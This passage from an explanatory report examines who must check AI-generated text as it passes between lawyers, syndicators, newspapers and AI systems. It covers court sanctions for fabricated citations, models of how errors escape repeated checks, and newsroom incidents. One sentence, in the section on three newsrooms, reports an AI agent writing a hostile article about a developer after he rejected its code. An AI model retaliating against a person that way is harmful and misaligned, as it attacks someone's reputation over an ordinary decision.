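Litigation is a good comparison for publishing because lawyers pass drafts to each other much as freelancers and syndicators do. A newspaper can often escape liability by showing that it reasonably trusted its supplier, but an American lawyer who signs a court filing can rarely use that excuse for the cases the filing cites. The duty to check them is non-delegable, meaning it stays with the signer even if someone else does the research.

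### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign each filing in a federal civil case. Whoever presents the filing certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. They must also believe that the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation. A court can punish a breach with a fine, an order to pay the opponent's legal fees or other measures.

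The US Supreme Court described this responsibility as personal and non-delegable in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), two lawyers largely copied a complaint that another lawyer had researched. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions against them for relying on his inquiry instead of making their own, even though he had not broken the rule himself. A newspaper that reprints an AP story also relies on the agency's inquiry, but *Appleby* protects the newspaper.

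Many states have similar rules, such as section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. Florida now goes further and requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Rule 11 does not punish every mistake. Under the notes to its 1983 version, what is reasonable can depend on circumstances such as the time available and reliance on another lawyer. This leeway helps a lawyer who has to rely on a client's account of a meeting, but it helps much less when the mistake is in a citation that takes a minute to look up.

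The rule is also almost the reverse of libel law. If a brief falsely accuses the roofer of fraud, he usually can't sue over it, because American law gives absolute privilege to statements related to a court case. But the lawyer still had a duty to look into the accusation before filing it.

### Two firms and one outline

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a woman suing her insurer and sought documents that State Farm considered privileged. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a ten-page brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates. Lawyers there put the research into the brief without knowing that it came from AI, and they did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

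Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a revised brief and told him they had updated the citations. The revised brief omitted those two authorities but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered a fuller explanation.

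He found that the lawyers' collective conduct amounted to bad faith. He struck the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Most of this covered his own fees, and $5,000 went toward the defense's fees. He did not penalize any lawyer individually. Their client, who had done nothing wrong, could no longer get the documents through that request.

K&L Gates was in roughly the same position as King Features, since it had received a professional's draft without knowing how he had written it. A publisher could cite such concealment in its defense. Wilner criticized the first firm for the concealment, but he also held K&L Gates responsible for not checking. He admitted that the invented authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him and that he had almost included them in an order. State Farm's lawyers had little chance to warn him because both sides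 had filed their briefs at the same time.

### AI tools as checkers

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), a lawyer drafted two briefs in an employment case, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were fabricated. Most of the decisions were real, but the quoted words did not appear in them. One long quotation about motions for summary judgment was attributed to a decision that never mentions summary judgment.

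The lawyer told the court he had not known that AI invents sources. The judges believed him but fined him $10,000. They wrote that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, and cannot leave this to AI, a law clerk or an intern.

Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, explains that the other programs were given properly formatted citations and had no means of detecting that they were fake. His conclusion that AI cannot verify AI is too broad, because a program that searches for each quotation in a database of decisions can expose a fabrication. If a program only reads the brief, it can check only whether a citation looks right, and adding more such programs helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

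### Excuses that courts reject

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a lawyer had used AI to revise a brief and blamed a paralegal's review for the failure to check it. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that a signer cannot meet the duty to check a filing by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had assigned the checking to a junior attorney as well as the paralegal.

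He made things worse the day after the other side exposed the fabrications, when he filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases decided. Masnick describes another corrected brief, from lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, that contained more fake cases. These lawyers seem to have treated the fabrications like typos, when even one was a good reason to recheck the whole document.

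Courts are more flexible about penalties than about the duty to check. Will fined the Delaware lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. In August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware let a lawyer off with a warning because the lawyer appreciated how serious his failure to review AI-drafted arguments had been (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2026).

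### Whether the opponent must check too

The winning side in *Noland* asked the court to make the plaintiff pay its legal fees. The court refused, partly because the winning side's lawyers had not reported the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. They had also supplied no evidence of their fees. LawNext suggested this might be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations.

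Other courts have since been more explicit. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the nonexistent cases his opponent cited. It wrote that lawyers' duty to respond to each other's arguments includes a basic check of the cases cited, but it did not sanction him, since he had cited no fake cases himself (ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*). In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that an opponent's failure to catch such errors gave it pause, though less than the errors themselves.

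Lawyers who catch fabrications can be paid for it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an Oregon appeal in which the court awarded just over $8,000 to the side that had found the errors. But in a New York case, a judge refused fees to a defendant whose reply had not mentioned the fake cases and who had joined the request for sanctions only after other defendants exposed them. Rule 11 also gives opponents a reason to check, because a court can order the signer to pay an opponent's fees under it only if someone has filed a motion for sanctions. Before filing one, the opponent must give the signer 21 days to withdraw the document.

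Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. The text of Rule 11 supports him because it binds only the people who present a document, not those who receive it. So far, courts have given lawyers more an incentive than a duty to check their opponents' filings. A lawyer who misses an opponent's fabrication may lose fees or an argument on appeal, but none of these courts fined anyone merely for missing one.

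Some opponents check filings much better than others. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. But in a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge found eight faulty uses of authority in a motion, and the opponent flagged only one. An opponent wants to defeat the argument, which may not require checking every case it cites.

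### A fake case in a judge's order

If neither side checks, a fabrication can become part of a court's decision, as happened in *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz* (2026), a California dispute over a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California reproduces the opinion, which traces the false citations through several documents.

A blogger's article on Reddit cited "Marriage of Twigg", supposedly a landmark 1984 custody decision by the California Supreme Court. The page the article cited belongs to an unrelated criminal case. A friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, whose former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, wanted shared custody of a dog. Munoz cited the case in her written statement to the court. Her lawyer, a cousin working for free, also cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a false citation for a second case, "Marriage of Teegarden".

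Torres's lawyer did not point out that either citation was false. After the family court ruled against Torres, it asked his lawyer to draft the formal order. Her draft cited both cases, and the court approved it.

Munoz's lawyer then cited both cases on appeal. When Torres's side finally objected that the cases were made up, she insisted that Twigg was a "legitimate California Supreme Court case" and supplied more citation details, which were also false. She later explained that she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations because they were in the court's official record. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy this way, by passing through real legal documents. Nobody established whether AI had invented Twigg, but the appeals court thought AI had apparently generated the Teegarden citation.

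The appeals court held that a judge who relies on fictional cases in any important way abuses the court's discretion, and that judges must verify the citations in orders that lawyers draft for them. California's standards already told judges who use generative AI to check its output, and the court considered checking equally important for judges who don't use it. Torres still lost, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and failed to object. The court fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000.

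In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial court's order that cited fake cases, because it could not meaningfully review a decision based on them. The same year, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew flawed rulings that their staff had used AI to help draft. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

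Rule 11 does not apply to judges. The main remedy for a false citation in a judge's order is an appeal or a request for correction, and a party who helped put the citation there may lose the right to challenge it.

### What the number of cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. It contained 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 on November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

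The number of new cases Charlotin recorded fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter. Langham (2026) saw "rapid acceleration" in July, when the American total was 1,240, but a running total can only grow, so the quarterly counts are more informative.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 earlier cases, about 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. So Charlotin seems to have found many older decisions late, and he will probably find more from recent quarters.

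Even an accurate count of cases would not measure how careful lawyers are. The number depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how often the AI fabricates something, how often the signer misses it, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If AI-assisted filings increased tenfold while signers missed fabrications half as often, there would still be five times as many cases.

The evidence on these factors is uneven:

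- **AI use** has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody seems to know how many filings involve it.
- **Fabrication** has probably become less common, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline in cases.
- **Detection** may be getting harder. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, which are harder to spot than nonexistent cases.

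There is no direct measure of care, so we can't conclude from the rise in 2025 that lawyers became more careless, or from the decline in 2026 that fines made them more careful.

Many of the people involved are not lawyers. By mid-October, Vaquill AI (2026) had counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Self-represented people must also make a reasonable inquiry, but they have no license to lose and may not know how to look up a case. The count for lawyers rose from 14 cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026.

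These numbers are small compared with the courts' total caseload. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* put the American rate at about one known fabrication case for every 41,000 cases filed since 2023. That is a minimum, because it counts only fabrications that someone caught, and most of those 41,000 cases may have involved no AI.

### Whether the strict rule works

Rule 11 is better at settling who is responsible for a mistake than at preventing one. In *Lacey* and *Leiske*, the judges found fault with the signers without having to decide whether one professional had reasonably trusted another. But the lawyers in Charlotin's database already had a duty to check, and they still didn't do it.

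Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000, counting both fines and fee awards, in American cases involving lawyers where a dollar figure was available. Embarrassment and a lost motion may deter lawyers more. Requiring a separate certificate, as Florida does, could remind some of them to check, but someone who signs a brief without reading the cases can sign a certificate just as easily. A certificate also would not help a lawyer who mistakenly believes the citations have been checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that State Farm's outside counsel admitted to nonexistent authorities in eight filings after a lawyer wrongly believed that her AI tool checked citations.

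Court filings are also much easier to check than most news. A legal citation identifies a case by volume and page, and a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project can compare it with more than 18 million others. The opponent receives every brief, has a financial reason to find mistakes in it and usually has a lawyer who is trained to find them. The judge may read the cited cases before ruling. The roofer, by contrast, doesn't see the news site's digest before it is published, and a newspaper's readers seldom have its sources to check.

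Looking up a citation, however, shows only that the case exists, not that it supports the argument, as Hicks points out. Most of the cases in the *Noland* brief would have passed that test, and only someone who opened them would have found that the quotations weren't in them.

Some facts in the news, such as the book titles in "Heat Index", are just as easy to look up, but no editor had a similar personal duty to check them. Private conversations are hard to verify in both settings, although a court can make the people involved testify.

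## What happens when each layer assumes another has checked

How well a long distribution chain catches errors depends on how many parties check the text and whether they miss the same errors. A text that passes through a freelancer, a syndicator and a newspaper could get three checks or none. In *Lacey*, apparently neither law firm checked the citations, so the second firm added no protection. The "Heat Index" pages reached readers in much the same way.

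### How many errors get through

Suppose a batch of AI text contains 1,000 false statements, and a freelancer, a syndicator and a newspaper each catch 60% of the errors that reach them. If the checks are independent, an error the freelancer missed is no harder for the syndicator to catch than any other. The freelancer then lets 400 errors through, the syndicator 160 and the newspaper 64.

If the freelancer checks and the other two merely rely on that check, all 400 reach the public.

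Now suppose all three check, but 30% of the errors are invisible to every checker. Each party working alone still catches 600 of the 1,000 errors, all from the 700 visible ones, so each check misses one visible error in seven. After three checks, about two visible errors remain (700 × 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7), along with the 300 invisible ones, for a total of about 302.

| Errors left after | Three independent checks | One check, two parties rely on it | Three checks with a shared blind spot |
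|---|---|---|---|
| The freelancer | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The syndicator | 160 | 400 | 314 |
| The newspaper | 64 | 400 | 302 |

If the checks share a blind spot, the second and third together remove 98 errors, compared with 336 if the checks are independent. The percentages are only illustrative, and real errors don't divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. But the first row is the same in all three columns, so a publisher that knows how well one checker performs still doesn't know how much a second would add. To find out, the publisher has to compare which errors each checker misses.

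### Models that check models

The last column probably fits language models that check each other's work better than it fits people with different sources. The models are trained on much of the same text, so they may miss the same false statements. Programs that only read a draft also lack the same outside evidence, which is why running several of them did not catch the errors in the *Noland* brief.

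The 60% in the example is realistic for at least one task. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in research papers. It did better on formulas (67%) than on prose (56%). People reviewed 316 possible mistakes the checker flagged in other papers and confirmed 263, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

To measure how much different systems overlap in the errors they miss, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Every system therefore missed the same 7%, much less than the 30% in the example, so a publisher could gain a good deal by using several different models.

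However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and a publisher that pools several systems gets the false alarms of all of them. In all seven errors that every system missed, he had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake, which left no wrong sentence to look up. If an AI summary of a story about the roofer drops the line saying the state cleared him, every remaining sentence may be true, and a second model given only the summary is unlikely to detect the omission.

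Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that all six chatbots they tested were least accurate on questions in Hindi. For those questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An editor who used one of them to check another's Hindi answer could easily get the same mistake twice. But the chatbots drew on noticeably different sources overall, so there is reason to expect some benefit from combining them.

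### When it pays to skip the check

A publisher also has to decide whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose 5% of articles contain a damaging error, each published error costs the publisher $1,000, and a $20 check catches 60% of errors. If nobody has checked an article, the publisher's check is worth $30 on average (5% × 60% × $1,000), which is $10 more than it costs. If the syndicator has already run an equally good, independent check, only 2% of articles still contain an error. The publisher's check is then worth $12 on average, which is $8 less than it costs.

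Skipping the check is therefore rational if the newspaper is right that the syndicator has checked. If the newspaper is wrong, it saves $20 but gives up $30 of protection on every article, and it may not find out until a reader complains. With these numbers, skipping looks better once the newspaper thinks it more than about 56% likely that the syndicator has checked.

The syndicator can reason the same way about the newspaper. Suppose a published error also costs the syndicator $1,000, and neither company can see what the other does. If each checks about 56% of articles at random, neither can gain by changing how often it checks, and about 20% of articles go unchecked. Their combined losses would be lowest if both checked every article, because the second check costs $20 and saves each company $12, or $24 in all. But the company paying for that check counts only its own $12.

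The second check is worth even less if the two companies' checkers miss some of the same errors. If both miss the same 30%, the newspaper's check is worth only about $4 once the syndicator has run its own. The newspaper would then be right to skip it, although 2% of the articles would still contain an error. It would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check, such as phoning the people quoted.

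The $1,000 covers only the newspaper's own losses. The roofer's lost customers count only if he is likely to sue and win, so a newspaper that expects the wire-service defense to protect it has less reason to check.

AI also makes articles cheaper to produce, so the $20 looks larger by comparison. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* quotes a Wall Street Journal profile of Nick Lichtenberg, who has written more than 600 AI-assisted stories for Fortune, including seven on one day in February. AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025. Lichtenberg checks his stories against the original documents but admits he is less thorough than a magazine's fact-checkers. Spending an hour fact-checking each story would have taken seven hours on that day in February.

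### AI text in American newspapers

The best estimate of how much AI text newspapers publish comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing, about 9% in all.

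The share of articles flagged for AI use was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 but only 1.7% at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest rate, at about 28%. Of 200 flagged articles the researchers examined from different newspapers, only seven disclosed the use of AI. An editor who buys or reprints such an article will usually have no label to prompt a closer look.

AI text can also enter an article that a person wrote. The detector classified a story in one California newspaper as human-written except for a quotation that its source had apparently generated with AI. It also flagged replies in "Dear Annie", an advice column that runs on many websites.

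These figures depend on the detector, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. But false alarms probably explain little of the 9%. In a test, Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release.

Russell and colleagues then fact-checked 100 articles from each group. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the human-written ones. The models may not account for the whole difference, because AI text is more common at small papers, which may also have fewer editors. If both samples were typical, about 4,000 of the AI-generated articles in the collection would contain such a claim, as would roughly 8,500 of the human-written ones, which are much more numerous.

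Those errors reached readers despite whatever checks the newspapers had made. At an error rate of 41%, one more $20 check that catches 60% of errors would pay for itself if each published error cost the newspaper $81. Newspapers that print such articles unchecked either don't know how often the articles are wrong or expect most errors to cost them almost nothing. The second explanation is quite plausible, since few readers complain about a wrong statistic and even fewer can sue over one.

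### How often AI answers about the news are wrong

When a reporter asks a chatbot about current events, the answer may already contain errors. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to measure how often this happens. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and then rated 2,709 answers.

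The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and often meant that a cited page did not support the claim. Gemini raised that average, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had serious errors in the quoted words or named the wrong speaker.

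A claim can pass through several layers without anyone supporting it, as happened when Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk. Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Wikipedia page, which attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article that only subscribers could open. Gemini also presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because the assistants use their reporting and the EBU wants regulators to act. The assistants have also changed since this test. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% in this one. The EBU does not appear to have published a new edition in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited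 the October 2025 figures.

The test by Suzgun and colleagues is the closest to an update, though it measured only factual accuracy. Over two weeks in February 2026, they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots answered about 88% correctly on average. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69%. Scores fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. BBC stories are also easy to find online, so a small local paper's stories would probably be harder.

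More than 70% of the errors in the study arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or none. When it had the right source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. An editor who uses a chatbot to check a text should therefore get better results by giving it the agency story and asking it to compare the two than by asking whether a claim is true.

The researchers also added false details to some questions. Models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these, and the weakest accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An editor who asks "In which speech did the mayor call the strikers parasites?" assumes that the mayor said it, and the model may supply a speech and a date even if the mayor never did.

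Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that none repeated the main falsehoods it tested on sensitive civic topics, but some gave outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

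### How well people catch errors in AI text

Most newsroom policies rely on a person to catch a model's errors, but people tend to trust a machine's output too much and discount evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. An editor makes the first by accepting a false sentence because a model wrote it, and the second by overlooking a false sentence because an AI checker did not flag it.

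Whether people correct AI errors seems to depend a good deal on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from AI when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Editors often face the same choice, since approving a paragraph takes one click and correcting it may mean finding interview notes.

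In late 2022, editors at the website CNET outlined 77 financial explainers, had an AI tool draft them, and then edited and expanded the drafts. Tobitt records that after someone pointed out errors in one article, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41. Some corrections were minor, such as incomplete company names. The same team that had approved the articles found the errors once it had a reason to look, which suggests that inattention was a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

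Some evidence also suggests that people search less well after a person or machine has already searched. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected and marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked over almost the whole board and rated their effort as high, so the people working after the robot apparently did not realize they were paying less attention.

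If that result carries over to editing, the model of independent checks would overestimate how many errors are caught even when everyone does check, because people who know about an earlier check would catch fewer errors. But the experiment used circuit boards, not news articles, and it did not test whether writers take less care when they know an editor will read the draft later.

### Which check failed in three newsrooms

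On the afternoon of February 13, 2026, the technology website Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. An AI agent had written a hostile article about him after he rejected its code. The Ars Technica article contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had fabricated. The site removed the article after an hour and 42 minutes, according to the times in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026).

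Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) explains that the site bans AI-generated material unless it is labeled and used for demonstration. Somebody broke that rule, and comparing each quotation with Shambaugh's own words would have helped. An editor could have checked his public blog, where he had written about the incident, or emailed him. The note does not explain how the quotations got into the article or whether an editor checked them, so it is unclear whether one check failed or two.

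The false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre lasted much longer at the New York Times. It appeared on April 14 and also ran in print, and the newspaper did not correct it until May 1, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. No editor caught the error before publication, but a reader questioned the quotation on social media the day after it appeared.

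In its editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), the Times attributes the missed check only to the reporter, its Canada bureau chief. Less than two weeks after the correction, the paper reminded its freelancers not to submit AI-generated material, although a staff member had written the article. A spokesperson told the Columbia Journalism Review that the reminder was unrelated to recent events (*Erroneous AI*, 2026).

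The third episode is the most troubling for anyone who relies on human review, because people did review the text. McClatchy, which owns newspapers in nearly 30 American markets, has a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that turns a reporter's story into summaries, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. The company requires a person to review each version before publication. In April 2026, its Sacramento Bee used the tool for an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake.

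Those reporters knew the material better than anyone else in the chain. But every element of the sentence may have looked familiar to them, because the tool had combined true details from their own work. To catch the error, somebody had to compare who said what in the two versions, not just look up each detail. That is slow, tedious work on a story the reporters thought they had finished. McClatchy disputes this account. It says its journalists confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed the line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction.

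The company's incentives also favored volume. At a staff meeting in March, an executive told journalists that "we need more stories and we need more inventory," according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists have withheld their bylines from the tool's articles. Their protest is understandable, but it may weaken the review, because reporters have a personal reason to read an article closely when their names are on it. McClatchy still depends on these reporters to catch the tool's mistakes.

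The Bee also runs simpler programs that fill in templates from official data on earthquakes and wildfires. SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found posts about earthquakes that the US Geological Survey had since retracted, with links to pages the agency had deleted. These posts may have matched the official data when they appeared, but no one checked the source again afterward. The newspaper notes in its label on the posts that the templates have been reviewed, but a reviewer can't tell from a template whether an earthquake happened.

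## Situations in which no one is bound to check

The Munich court thought that victims of false AI summaries would face a gap in protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations. Other critics see gaps elsewhere, but they use the word for at least four different problems:

- Nobody has a duty to check. A newspaper can recommend a novel that does not exist without breaking any law.
- Somebody has a duty but does not perform it. The lawyers in *Lacey* had to check their citations, and apparently none of them did.
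- Somebody breaks a duty, but the person harmed has no remedy. A European news site that publishes an unreviewed AI article without a label may breach Article 50 of the AI Act, but that provision gives no damages to a person the article harms.
- The person harmed has a remedy but can't use it, because whoever is responsible is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

Only the first is strictly a verification gap, because no one has a duty to check. A new duty could fill that gap but would do little about the second problem, where a duty already exists.

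The answer also depends on what counts as a duty. The table includes liability for carelessness in defamation law because a publisher often has to check to be careful. If only express requirements counted, very few duties would exist outside court filings.

| Case | Writer or operator | Syndicators, publishers and hosts | AI companies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A syndicated story falsely accuses a private person, and the writer hid his use of AI | Must take reasonable care, and has often promised accuracy by contract | The syndicator must take care; newspapers may be able to rely on it | Fault is hard to prove if they warned the writer | A duty that nobody performed |
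| A summer guide recommends invented books and quotes invented experts | At most a contractual promise to the syndicator | At most contractual promises to each other | None to readers | No duty to the public |
| Several websites repeat dangerous advice | Usually none to strangers | Usually none to strangers | Unsettled | Mostly no duty |
| An AI summary falsely accuses a roofer, and a second AI system cites it | No human writer | Depends on who copied the summary and where | The first must take care; the second may owe nothing in America if its summary is accurate | A duty at the start of the chain that is hard to enforce |
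| An AI agent attacks a named person, and nobody knows who runs it | Must take reasonable care | The host owes nothing in America, but must act on a clear complaint in the EU | Unsettled, and several may be involved | A remedy out of reach |

### A false accusation and a hidden chatbot

If the hammock article in "Heat Index" had called Mark Ellison a thief, Marco Buscaglia and King Features would both have had a duty to be careful, even if the newspapers could rely on their supplier. Ellison might not have collected much from Buscaglia, a freelancer, but he could also have sued King Features, which Hearst owns.

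The result changes if the article accuses an American senator. She would have to prove actual malice, which neither a freelancer who believed the chatbot nor an editor who never read the page would have. Everyone in the chain could publish the accusation unchecked without owing her anything. American courts accepted this verification gap decades ago to protect criticism of powerful people, so it has little to do with AI.

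### Invented books and experts

The ten invented novels in the summer guide did not damage anyone's reputation in a way that a court would recognize. Any promises of accuracy that Buscaglia, King Features and the newspapers made were to one another, not to readers. So a reader who spent time looking for one of the novels, such as "Tidewater Dreams", almost certainly had no legal claim.

European law is similar. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect statements too, and truth usually becomes a legal issue only when a statement infringes somebody's rights. Some fields have stricter rules. Advertisers, for instance, must describe products accurately whether a person or a model writes the copy, so a bookshop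 that advertised "Tidewater Dreams" for sale could break the law with a description that a newspaper may lawfully print.

Wachter and colleagues argue that this gap matters even though each error does little harm. They call plausible but inaccurate output "careless speech" and see its main danger as cumulative, because many small errors gradually make shared knowledge less reliable. They acknowledge that this harm is hard to measure, and no individual suffers enough of it to sue.

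### Dangerous advice on several websites

Suppose a food blogger asks a chatbot how to preserve beans at home, and it answers that boiling the sealed jars for ten minutes makes them safe. This is wrong, because the spores that cause botulism can survive boiling. The blogger publishes the instruction, four other websites copy it, and a reader becomes seriously ill.

Under *Winter*, the mushroom case, the websites probably had no duty to investigate. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* cites a long line of similar American decisions on careless errors in publications. It also cites the law professor Jane Bambauer, who explains some of them on the ground that publishers owe strangers no general duty to be accurate. However, some courts have allowed negligent misrepresentation claims, at least when the error concerned an objective, verifiable fact. How to preserve beans safely is such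 a fact, so the reader would have an argument, although many precedents are against her.

A person harmed by bad information would have a stronger claim if she had a closer relationship with its source. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care over its chatbot's answers, and a doctor who gives a patient dangerous advice may be liable for malpractice. A company that printed an unsafe instruction in the manual for its canning jars could be liable for a defective product. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive covers personal injury, but it excludes information, so a claim against an ordinary website would probably fail.

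When several sites repeat the same AI answer, the reader may not remember which one she used, and five matching pages look like independent confirmation. This seems the most serious of the five gaps, because the injury can be severe and anyone could have checked the advice against an official guide.

### When one AI system cites another

Suppose an AI search summary falsely reports that the state revoked a roofer's license for fraud. A local business directory copies the summary, and another company's chatbot then cites the directory's page.

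The first company created the accusation and could be liable if it was negligent. The second company accurately summarized a web page, so Section 230 would probably protect it in America.

A German court might require the second company to act on a complaint from the roofer. But the chatbot's answer would match the page it cites, so someone would need to check independent evidence, such as the state's license register, to find the error.

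The roofer may also be unable to prove where the accusation began, because the first system may be generating a different summary by the time he hears of it. If that system later finds the accusation on a page that copied the chatbot's answer, each company can cite a source for it.

Well-documented chains of this kind are hard to find, but Wachter and colleagues describe related ways that errors spread. A teenager in the United States who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by replacing English words one at a time. Few people read the pages, so the mistakes received little scrutiny. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it treated the language as English with an accent. This suggests, but does not prove, that Wikipedia was the cause.

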